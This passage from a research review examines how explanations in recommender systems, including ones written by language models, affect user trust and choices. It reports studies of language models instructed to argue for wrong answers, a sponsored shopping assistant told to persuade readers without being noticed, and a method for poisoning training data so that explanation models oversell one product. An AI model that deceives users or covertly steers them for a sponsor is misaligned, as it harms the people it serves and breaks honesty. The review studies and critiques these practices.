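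| Experiment | Participants learned the correct answers | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had been right half the time | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

People who learned the correct answers relied less on an advisor with a bad record. People who didn't learn them were about as likely to follow an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had always been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.)

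The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisors. Overall, people adopted the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. But a poor record reduced the language model's influence more. People switched to its final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors. This fits Dietvorst's finding that people are harder on machines, although Jones and colleagues point out that the human advisors may have explained even correct answers too badly to get much credit for them.

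People also trusted the language model from the start. In the fourth experiment, they sided with it in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record. After a run of correct advice, this figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

Participants in the second experiment evidently saw through some of the advisor's false arguments. In the first four conversations, when the advisor disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet those whose advisor had always been wrong were just as ready to believe it in the fifth conversation. Similarly, a film viewer might recognize that several recommendations were bad without concluding that the recommender itself is bad.

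Some people also followed advisors they didn't trust. In the first experiment, participants rated the reliability of the advisor that had always been wrong at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its final answer. They had been very unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

The third experiment also tested whether giving reasons makes a difference. Some participants got no conversation, only a message stating which answer was correct. Among participants who had learned that the advisor was wrong four times, the message persuaded 6% and a conversation persuaded 21%. A fluent argument may therefore still persuade some people after the advisor has lost credibility. But conversations were more persuasive whatever the advisor's record, and on the main measure there was no sign that they slowed the loss of trust.

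All five conversations took place in one sitting, and nobody earned money for correct answers. The experiments can't show what would happen over months of choosing films or restaurants. They do suggest that the loss of trust depends on how clearly people find out that the advice was bad.

### Why disappointment is weak feedback

A person who watches a recommended film learns whether they like it, which seems to be the kind of feedback that some of Jones's participants lacked. But this feedback reveals much less about the system than a correct answer does. Even a good recommender will sometimes suggest a film the viewer dislikes, so one disappointment is only weak evidence that the system is bad.

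Suppose a viewer likes 80% of the films recommended by a careful service and would like 60% of those recommended by one that oversells. After ten films, about one in eight viewers at the careful service would have been disappointed at least four times, while about one in six at the overselling service would have been disappointed no more than twice. These viewers would have good reason to draw the wrong conclusion about which kind of service they were using. If they watched a film every fortnight, it could take them most of a year to discover the mistake.

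Viewers also can't tell whether a film they gave three stars was the best available that evening or whether the service failed to recommend one they would have loved. Jones's participants, by contrast, had only two possible answers, so when they learned that one was wrong, they knew what the advisor should have said.

People may put a bad film down to a difference in taste, and the type of explanation may give them someone other than the service to blame. If a friend's name persuaded them to try a band, they may decide that the friend has bad taste. If the explanation was "because you liked *Casino Royale*", they may conclude that their own tastes have changed. If it was a neighbour histogram, which shows how users with similar tastes rated the item, they can blame those few dozen strangers.

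Even people who blame the system may misunderstand why it gave bad advice. Jones's participants rated it almost equally likely that the advisor's false statements were mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In fact, the researchers had told it to argue for the wrong answers. A user who mistakes a sales pitch for an honest error may well give the service another chance.

With other products, users get feedback too late or can't separate the product's effect from other causes. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice, where results may take a long time and depend on many other things. A camera buyer who takes dull photographs for six months may not know whether they need a better camera or more practice.

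Some people never become suspicious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and finds that most studies measure only reliance. It describes an experiment in which people choosing cars found a language model's search tool more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. It also cites evidence that explanations alone can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, perhaps by making an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

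Users can tell much more easily that an explanation was wrong when it makes a specific claim. If a booking site recommends a hotel "because it is quiet" and noise from a nightclub keeps the guest awake, the guest knows that the site's explanation was wrong. A loss of trust is therefore most plausible when users can check the claim, and least plausible when the explanation is vague praise such as "you'll love this". If so, the fear of losing trust would discourage a company from making false statements but do little to stop it from exaggerating.

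### Trust gained from empty explanations

If disappointments reduce trust only slowly, people's initial trust matters more. An explanation may raise this initial trust even if it tells them nothing. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information, could produce levels of trust similar to those from real explanations.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, got a different result with 37 adolescents who used Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. Twelve students saw a real explanation, which estimated how many attempts they would need and showed a histogram of how many their peers had needed. Another twelve read only that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The other thirteen saw recommendations without explanations. After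 five exercises, all answered questions about trust.

Ooge and colleagues measured trust by averaging students' answers about the site's competence, benevolence and integrity, its transparency, and whether they intended to return. Students who saw real explanations trusted the site significantly more than those who saw placebo explanations or none. A randomly chosen student with a real explanation had about a 76% chance of scoring higher than one with no explanation. Trust did not differ significantly between students with placebo explanations and those with none.

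Part of that advantage is unsurprising, because the score included how transparent the site seemed, and only one group had received real information about how the site worked. When the researchers asked students directly whether they trusted the recommendations, real explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with the placebo or no explanation. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

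The placebo explanation seemed to affect students' behaviour. Those who saw it accepted more recommendations than those who saw no explanation (*p* = 0.039), even though they didn't report more trust. The students without an explanation may have gone back to the full list of exercises because it at least labelled each one easy, average or hard.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found signs of the opposite pattern. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them an AI's predictions, which were right only half the time. Half of the participants also read plausible explanations that had nothing to do with how the predictions came about. Among the 31 people who completed the trust questionnaire, those who read explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from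 −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the others. But only 7 of the 40 people who read explanations changed any answer to match the AI's, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not. None of these differences was statistically significant.

When Ooge's students were asked directly about trust, their answers had little to do with how transparent they found the site (a rank correlation of 0.16) and were more closely related to how satisfied they were with the level of the exercises. They may have trusted the site mainly because its recommendations suited them. If so, a service that kept recommending unsuitable items would probably lose trust after the first impression, however well it explained them.

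## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations described so far came from templates, which are fixed sentences or charts that a program fills in with an item's features or other people's ratings. A template can give only the kinds of reason its designer thought of, whereas a language model can write a new text for every user and item, in any tone the service asks for. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) puts the cost at about a hundredth of a US cent per text with a small model.

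The language model usually writes its explanation after the recommender has selected an item. For a film, the service gives the model the title and some facts about the viewer, and the model writes a reason for the recommendation. It can do this without any information about how the recommender chose the film.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that an explanation can have little connection to how the recommendation was made. GPT-4 Turbo chose films based on what a viewer had already seen, then wrote two explanations for each choice. One explanation for *Ready Player One* compared its contest to *The Hunger Games* and its virtual world to *Jumanji*, which the viewer had seen. The other compared the film to "Willy Wonka, Tron, and a Rubik's Cube in a blender". The instructions for this second explanation didn't mention the viewer's history, even though the model had used that history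 to choose the film.

### When a generated explanation misleads

Maes and colleagues argue that an explanation misleads when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. In their two examples about *The Bourne Identity*, the inaccuracies have different consequences for the viewer.

In the unfaithful example, the text gives the spy hero as the reason for a choice that the system based on other users' ratings. A model that writes its text after the choice is made could easily make this mistake, because its input includes the viewer's favourite films, which are full of spies, but may not include the ratings. A viewer who believes the text and is tired of spies might ask for fewer of them and find that the recommendations hardly change, because the system relies on the ratings of people with similar tastes.

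Maes and colleagues attribute the false claim about Paris in one example to language models' tendency to give too much weight to a user's latest message. If a viewer has just mentioned a trip to Paris, for instance, the explanation might cite Paris even though the system matched the films on genre and cast. The truthful version in their paper describes *The Bourne Identity* as another action-packed spy film with famous actors.

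A service can catch the Paris error by checking the text against its catalogue. Checking whether an explanation is faithful is harder because it requires a record of what influenced the recommendation. Maes and colleagues discuss one method, which measures the overlap between the facts that influenced the recommendation and those that influenced the explanation. They consider it debatable whether a language model that makes the recommendation itself can give its true reasons.

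One proposal for finding misleading explanations is to measure whether the text is factual, whether it is faithful, and how much it increases acceptance. Unless users also rate the item again after trying it, these measurements could miss an explanation like the neighbour histogram, which can be true and still make people expect too much of the item.

### False reasons make wrong answers more convincing

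Much of the evidence that untrue explanations persuade people comes from outside recommender research. Maes and colleagues rely partly on *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 1,192 people in the United States rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could change their answer. About half the participants saw only this verdict, while the others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3. Roughly half of the verdicts were wrong, and the reasons given for the wrong verdicts were deceptive.

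Compared with correct verdicts, wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false reason increased both effects by over 40%, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's initial ratings tended to be accurate, which left more room on the scale for deceptive explanations to change them. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare verdicts avoids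 this problem, so it is better evidence that the reasons themselves had an effect.

Some false explanations were less convincing because they wouldn't have supported the verdict even if true. The recommendation "You'll love this comedy because it won a prize for its costumes" has the same fault. Explanations with this fault raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than explanations that would have proved the verdict if true. The difference was similar for true headlines but not statistically significant. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

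The researchers had the model write five explanations of each kind for every statement and used the best, so these results show the effects of selected explanations. The trivia items are also less dependable than the headlines. In one published example, the "honest" explanation describes an aircraft's black box as black, and the "deceptive" one describes it as orange, its usual colour.

In *When AI Persuades*, people also trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers. But whether a film is a good recommendation depends on the viewer's taste, while the truth of a headline doesn't depend on the reader. The findings therefore apply most directly to explanations that make a specific claim about an item, such as that a hotel is quiet. They apply less to explanations that make a film sound exciting without saying anything false.

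### Explanations that mention films the viewer has seen

Feng and colleagues tested film explanations in a preregistered experiment. The 759 US participants marked which of ten popular films they had seen. For each film a participant had seen, the system suggested related films until it reached one that was new to them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no explanations, generic explanations that described only the recommended film, or contextualised explanations that also linked it to films the participant had seen. Everyone answered questions about each recommendation on a seven-point scale.

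| Average rating | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Transparency, trust and scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |

Contextualised explanations raised willingness to watch by about a quarter of a point compared with no explanation. Generic ones seemed to lower it by the same amount, but this is less certain because the test that found the drop treated all 2,740 ratings as independent, although each person gave 3.6 of them on average. In a second analysis that allowed for this, only the increase, of the two effects, remained statistically significant.

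The clearest result is the gap of about half a point between the two kinds of explanation. The references to familiar films may not explain all of it, because the published examples also differ in tone. The contextualised text for *Interstellar* describes a desperate quest, while the generic one calls the film "a space burrito". People may have been less willing to watch films with generic explanations because they disliked the jokes.

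The effect on trust is hard to isolate. Feng and colleagues averaged ratings of trust, transparency and scrutability, and contextualised explanations raised this average by 0.44 compared with no explanation. A text that names films the viewer has seen will almost inevitably score higher on "The text helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on". If that answer alone had risen by 1.3 points, the average would have risen by 0.44 with no change in trust. However, in follow-up interviews with 30 participants, one said she trusted the explanation because it mentioned familiar films.

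An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), reports that contextualised explanations were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. The average of persuasiveness and satisfaction did not differ significantly in that version but did in the final one, so the effect on this average is probably small.

Feng and colleagues conclude that mentioning more films in an explanation improves people's responses, but their analysis can't establish this. It pooled all three groups, including the two that saw no references to their viewing history, and found that people were more willing to watch a suggested film when the system had a longer history to work from. The system extended the history only when a participant had already seen a film it suggested, so people with longer histories had seen more of its suggestions and may have been keener on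 that kind of film.

The system also knew only which films people had seen, not which they had liked. An explanation that compares a new film to one the viewer hated could put them off something they would enjoy. If it is worded "because you liked" the old film, it is also false. Feng and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in a system that attributes to them tastes they don't have.

Nobody watched the films, so none of the measures covers enjoyment after viewing. The question about effectiveness measured only perceived effectiveness, and explanations made little difference to it. The interviews suggest that some explanations helped people to reject a film, which can be just as useful as persuading them to watch one. One man said he had understood "the movies weren't for me".

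The study excluded 642 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, mostly for inattentive, hasty or careless answers. People who skim a streaming page may respond less to a text of up to 100 words than the remaining participants did. In a repeat with 140 people and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average willingness ratings were 4.62 without explanations, 4.58 with generic ones and 4.98 with contextualised ones. Ratings were again higher with contextualised explanations, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis that allowed for repeated ratings.

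### Tailoring that adds nothing relevant

Personalizing an explanation doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an invented city that was planning flood defences. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. For some participants, it explained its arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version included praise and emojis.

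Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The neutral assistant without personal references lowered their confidence the most. Adding only personal references or only warmth made it about 7 points less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as before. Neither feature significantly changed trust. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

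Personal references may persuade when they are evidence about the choice, which would explain the contrast with the film experiment. The films a viewer has seen help predict whether they will like another, but a gardener's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such references may dilute the arguments. However, the 7-point differences were only just statistically significant, and the contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, so length may have contributed.

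### Persuasive wording and correct decisions

An explanation could also change how often people make the right decision. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested this with tasks that have correct answers. Half of the 320 participants judged whether people in census records earned more than the equivalent of $108,000 today. The other half judged whether pupils had passed a course. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, made their own choice, and learned whether they were right.

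One group for each task saw only the predictions. The other groups also read a narrative explanation in one of three styles. For the neutral style, the researchers simply asked the model to explain its prediction. For the somewhat persuasive style, they asked for "a persuasive style", and for the extremely persuasive style, "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In an extreme example, the model described a 28-year-old executive as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph".

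The type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy (*p* = 0.44). It did affect reliance, the share of cases in which people followed the prediction, but accounted for only about 3% of the variation between participants. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase fell just short of significance with somewhat persuasive explanations and was smaller with extremely persuasive ones.

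People relied on the model more when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations weakened this discrimination. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which helps to explain why accuracy stayed about the same. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are right, *c* the share of right predictions that people follow, and *w* the share of wrong ones that they follow. With two possible answers, people's accuracy is

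*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. Suppose people follow 90% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They then follow it in 81% of cases and are right in 75%, made up of the 63% where they follow a right prediction and the 12% where they reject a wrong one. If an explanation raises the shares they follow to 93% and 67%, they follow the model in about 85% of cases but are still right in 75%, so a company that measured only acceptance would see an improvement.

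Persuasive wording may have done some harm. Of 80 people, 24 were more accurate than the model when shown the prediction alone, and 25 of 80 were when shown neutral explanations. The number was 18 with somewhat persuasive explanations and 19 with extreme ones. These differences could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading extreme explanations, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

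The researchers instructed the model to be "extremely persuasive", and software confirmed that the resulting texts contained more persuasive language. But the neutral explanations raised acceptance the most, so in that sense they were the most persuasive. In the flood experiment, too, the plain assistant persuaded people best, and some of the people Feng and colleagues interviewed found the film descriptions "over the top". None of these results is strong alone, but together they suggest that an explanation can mislead people without sounding like an advertisement.

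Only part of this applies to matters of taste. Users of a film service may also follow poor suggestions more readily when they come with a fluent explanation. But an explanation could help these users more than it helped the participants here, who already had the facts in a table. A viewer who knows nothing about a film can learn from the explanation that it is slow or violent.

People using a recommender would also make different errors. The model predicted both "pass" and "fail", and its explanations supported both. A recommender's explanations nearly always favour the item, so people who believe them too readily will tend to overestimate it. These participants also learned straight after each case whether they had chosen correctly, whereas viewers don't find this out so soon after choosing a film.

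### Researching a product with a language model

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to compare pairs of sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The correct choice was the vehicle with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered questions directly and showed its calculations.

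People who used the model took about 1.6 minutes per comparison, against 3.4 minutes with ordinary search, and rated the experience higher (4.41 out of 5 against 3.10). They were just as accurate in the first four comparisons, at 95% against 92%. The researchers had chosen the fifth comparison because the model tended to get it wrong, giving a large vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of model users chose correctly in that comparison, against 93% of those who used ordinary search.

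The success of people who used the model depended entirely on its answers. Of these 51 people, 30 asked a single question about the last pair. The 23 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong vehicle, and the 7 who got a right answer chose the right one. None of those who received the implausibly small figure asked about it again. Afterwards, people who had used the model considered their results as reliable as the other participants considered theirs.

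In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted figures in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the more certain figures were also marked in green. The highlighting prompted people to ask the model again. But the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for any further question, so asking again was more useful than it might be in practice.

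Participants in the first experiment could use only one tool, whereas shoppers can check a model's answer elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on three of six factual questions and let them search the web. People still accepted wrong answers. Some checked everything and others never checked, and whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with a warm version more than a neutral one.

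The questions in these experiments had objectively correct answers, so the results show how people handle false claims about a product, but not whether they would enjoy owning it. A shopper can't find out from a second search whether they will find a vehicle fun to drive.

### What newer models may change

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. GPT-3 wrote the texts about headlines and the highlighted answers about vehicles, while GPT-4 Turbo and a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the film explanations. The flood experiment tested the newer GPT-5.4 with people, but it concerned a public budget rather than a product or a film.

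Marusich and colleagues also gave their instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used software to compare the tone and persuasiveness of the resulting texts with those from GPT-4o. The strength of the language varied between models, but the three styles differed from each other in similar ways. They therefore don't expect very different results if the experiment is repeated with people. This is a reasonable guess, but readers may respond differently to texts that score alike on such measures.

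A newer model might well get the vehicle's cargo space right where GPT-3.5 got it wrong, so 47% is a poor estimate of how often shoppers would choose correctly today. People's failure to check is less likely to have changed. If errors become rarer, users will have more reason to trust the model and will get less practice at noticing its mistakes.

Better models should also make fewer mistakes like the one about Paris, but their explanations won't necessarily be more faithful. If a separate system has already chosen the film, the model writing the explanation can't give the real reason unless the service supplies it.

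## Explanations that serve the seller

A service may prefer not to reveal why it recommended an item. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl raised this problem in their 2000 paper, giving the example of a system that claims to personalize its recommendations but promotes overstocked or high-margin goods. An honest explanation would mention the excess stock or the margin, but the shop will probably sell more by mentioning the customer's tastes.

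In a 2026 paper for the OECD, Denmark's competition authority lists self-preferencing, in which a platform artificially promotes its own offers, among the potentially harmful ranking practices it has recently investigated. Maes and colleagues add that the companies whose items appear on a platform also have an incentive to persuade, and that a system's owner can pick a type of explanation that makes the system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy than it is. For example, "popular with other viewers" sounds less intrusive than "based on what you watched."

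### Why tuning to clicks favours persuasion

A shop learns within seconds whether a customer clicked on a recommendation, and soon afterwards whether they bought the item. It learns whether they regretted the purchase only weeks later, if at all.

Suppose a shop recommends a camera to 100,000 customers with a plain explanation and to 100,000 others with a persuasive one. In the first group, 2% buy the camera, and in the second, 2.5% do. Later, 10% of the buyers in the first group and 25% of those in the second return it. The shop earns $20 on each camera kept and loses $10 on each one returned.

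| | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras sold | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Cameras returned | 200 | 625 |
| Profit | $34,000 | $31,250 |

The persuasive explanation does 25% better if the shop counts only initial sales, but earns 8% less once returns are included.

Product returns at least leave a record, but a viewer can't return a film, and one who regrets watching it may do nothing that the service can detect. If they cancel their subscription four months later, nobody will trace the decision to the explanation shown with the film.

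Explanations can come to oversell without anyone at the company intending it. Overselling attracts clicks, so software that tries several explanations and keeps those that get the most clicks will tend to keep the ones that oversell.

### Field tests that count clicks and plays

Published tests on working services mostly use these early signals. In *Explicit Factor Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2014), Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues compared explanations shown to online shoppers. One group saw personalized explanations, which named a product feature that mattered to the shopper and on which the product did well, and clicked on 4.34% of recommendations. A group told that others had also viewed the product clicked on 3.22%, and a group shown no explanation clicked on 3.20%.

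The samples were large enough that the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison measured clicks, not returns or buyers' later ratings. The personalized text may have helped shoppers find products that suited them, or it may only have made the products sound more suitable. Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment is a reason for caution, because people preferred explanations about features they had chosen but judged the cameras less accurately when given those explanations.

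Zhang's system could also produce "disrecommendations", which told shoppers that a product did poorly on a feature they cared about, but a shop that measures success only by clicks has no reason to use them.

In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (2018), James McInerney and colleagues at Spotify described a system that learned which explanations each listener responded to while learning which music to recommend. It improved engagement in tests with live traffic. Engagement meant that people played the music, which is better evidence than a click because they heard at least some of it. But plays don't show how listeners would rate the music or whether they stayed with the service longer. The more recent YouTube Music tests that Steele describes have the same limitation, since they measured exploration and engagement.

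These companies may well have looked at cancellations and complaints privately, but the published results don't show whether an explanation that won a test would still have won if the researchers had asked people a month later what they thought of the item.

### A shopping assistant with sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a service openly gives a language model a commercial aim. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored.

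After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the average share of named books that were sponsored, with participants who noticed nothing scored as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
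| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Position on the page and the switch from a search page to a conversation made little difference to that share. Instructing the assistant to persuade raised it by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral assistant, so at least about a third of participants chose a different book than they otherwise would have. The five models did not differ significantly.

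This effect is far larger than that of the persuasive narratives Marusich and colleagues tested, probably in part because the assistant also controlled what people learned about the alternatives. It used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books and hardly any of the others. It was also much more likely to attach caveats to the other books than to the sponsored ones (a difference of 55 points) or to describe them flatly (42 points). It rarely made things up, though it did so about 3 points more often for sponsored books.

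People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant had talked down or neglected the other books. This is a correlation, because the models chose when to use each technique. The finding still matters for checking the accuracy of explanations. Every sentence about a sponsored book could be true, and someone checking only those sentences would miss a dull three-line description of another book that the reader would have liked more.

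### What participants noticed, and what labels changed

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive assistant reported any steering. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, it became less persuasive, but only 14.6% of people noticed any steering.

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margins of error, the labels might have lowered the share by as much as 12 points or not at all. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. More than half of the people who had been told that the assistant would promote certain books still chose one of them.

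The detection score of 35.1% in the labelled group probably understates what people saw. Participants first had to say whether they had perceived any bias, and someone who had read "Sponsored" beside a book may have considered that ordinary advertising rather than bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people noticed the label but did not apply it to the assistant's arguments. In some conversations, the assistant presented the sponsorship as a sign of the book's quality.

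### Whether the persuaded readers were worse off

Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. In each of the five groups, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant had convinced people, reasoning that those who had merely given in would have taken the money.

The conclusion about conviction seems right, but it doesn't follow that the persuasion was harmless. Nobody had read the books yet. Someone misled by a glowing description will want to keep the book just as much as someone informed by it, so the choice between book and dollar measures something close to a first rating. A second rating would have required people to read the book. After collecting the data, the researchers learned that they couldn't supply the e-books, and they paid participants the retail price instead.

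The harm in this experiment may have been small because the sponsored book was always among the closest matches to what the reader had asked for. The assistant was promoting one plausible book over others. A real sponsor might pay to promote a worse match, or might pay to reach readers who would enjoy the book.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose between the book and the dollar again. In the groups with a persuasive assistant, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral assistant and barely changed with the search page. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built in conversation may be unusually fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. But shoppers are seldom told about sponsorship afterwards, and a company would find no sign of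 the problem in its own surveys. People who used an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, though they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it soon.

### A seller who tampers with the explanations

The persuasion can also come from outside the platform. In *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) considered someone who wants to promote one product and can plant fake reviews in the training data for a platform's explanation-writing model. They had GPT-4 write persuasive texts about a shampoo, a doll and a bike listed on Amazon, appealing to scarcity, expert authority or other buyers' approval. Then they trained four small open models on a mixture of these texts and ordinary explanations for other products.

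The trained models wrote persuasively about the chosen product and normally about everything else, so spot checks of random products would probably have found nothing wrong. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 explanations for ten products and had it rank them by persuasiveness. They scored the promoted product 1 if it came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. A product placed at random among ten would average

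(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10 ≈ 0.29.

Tampering with the models raised the promoted products' scores from 0.22–0.32, about what chance would produce, to 0.82–0.92, meaning they came first most of the time.

In a second test, GPT-3.5 played a shopper with a real customer's purchase history. It chose between the product the customer bought next and the promoted one, and picked the promoted one in 20% to 50% of cases. Chen and colleagues describe these as users who abandoned their intended purchases, but GPT-3.5 made all the choices. Ten volunteers helped check whether GPT-3.5 judged persuasiveness as people do, and the agreement was only moderate. It is also unclear how often the simulated shopper would have picked the promoted product with untampered explanations, so the full 20% to 50% can't be attributed to the tampering.

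The study is good evidence that someone can plant this kind of bias, but weak evidence about how many people would fall for it. It also found that telling the tampered models to avoid biased explanations reduced choices of the promoted product by about 10% at best, and in several cases not at all.

### When persuasion helps the user

Defenders of persuasion can accept all of this and still argue, as Sharma and Cosley did, that persuasion can lead people to unfamiliar things they will enjoy. On this view, the problem with the book experiment was that what to promote was chosen at random, not that persuasion was used.

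The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a company can't establish that it is helping users by reporting that they liked what it persuaded them to try. Suppose that after a plain explanation, 30 of every 100 listeners try a band and give it 4.0 stars on average. After a persuasive explanation, 50 try it and give it 3.6. That looks respectable. But if the 50 include the original 30, and those listeners like the band as much as before, the other 20 must have given it

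(50 × 3.6 − 30 × 4.0)/20 = 3.0 stars.

The persuasion affected only those 20 people, and their opinion doesn't show in the average for all 50. Whether they benefited depends on what they would have played otherwise. If it was an old favourite worth 4 stars, the persuasion made their evening worse.

One evening may be too short a test for music, since a new band can offer years of listening. A better test would randomly assign listeners to plain or persuasive explanations and compare how much they enjoyed everything they played over several months. The results would favour persuasive explanations if listeners returned to the new band without a prompt, or gave it a higher rating when they could no longer see the explanation.

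Knowing which items get the most persuasive text would also help reveal a service's motive. If the service is trying to overcome its users' caution, it should push hardest for items that it predicts they will love. If it is selling their attention, it will use the strongest language for the items that pay best, including those with mediocre predicted ratings. Someone with access to the predictions, payments and texts could check this fairly easily by comparing paid and unpaid items with the same predicted rating. Outsiders seldom have that access, and Salvi and colleagues remark that such systems are hard to audit without their objectives and logs.

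People's reactions to a full disclosure are weaker evidence. Most of those who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship, which counts against the idea that they felt cheated. But at that point they knew the book mainly from what the assistant had told them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which publish material that their users supply. Article 27 requires platforms with a recommender system to set out its "main parameters" in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must give the most significant criteria for what people see, the reasons for the criteria's relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters.

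This duty requires platforms to describe the system, but not to explain each recommendation. A marketplace could state in its terms that it ranks products by past purchases, popularity and commission, and still put "Picked for you" beside a blender that earns it a high commission. The article also doesn't cover many of the services discussed so far. A shop that sells only its own stock, or a streaming service that licenses its films, generally isn't an online platform under the Act, which also exempts most small firms from the duty.

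Consumer law applies more broadly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers all traders who deal with consumers. It prohibits false information and presentations likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct", if either is likely to change a decision such as whether to buy. Traders also may not leave out material information that the average consumer needs. The directive allows obvious exaggeration in advertising.

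The table applies these rules to Herlocker's case of the overstocked shop. Only the first and last rows are fairly clear, and a court would look at the details in all four.

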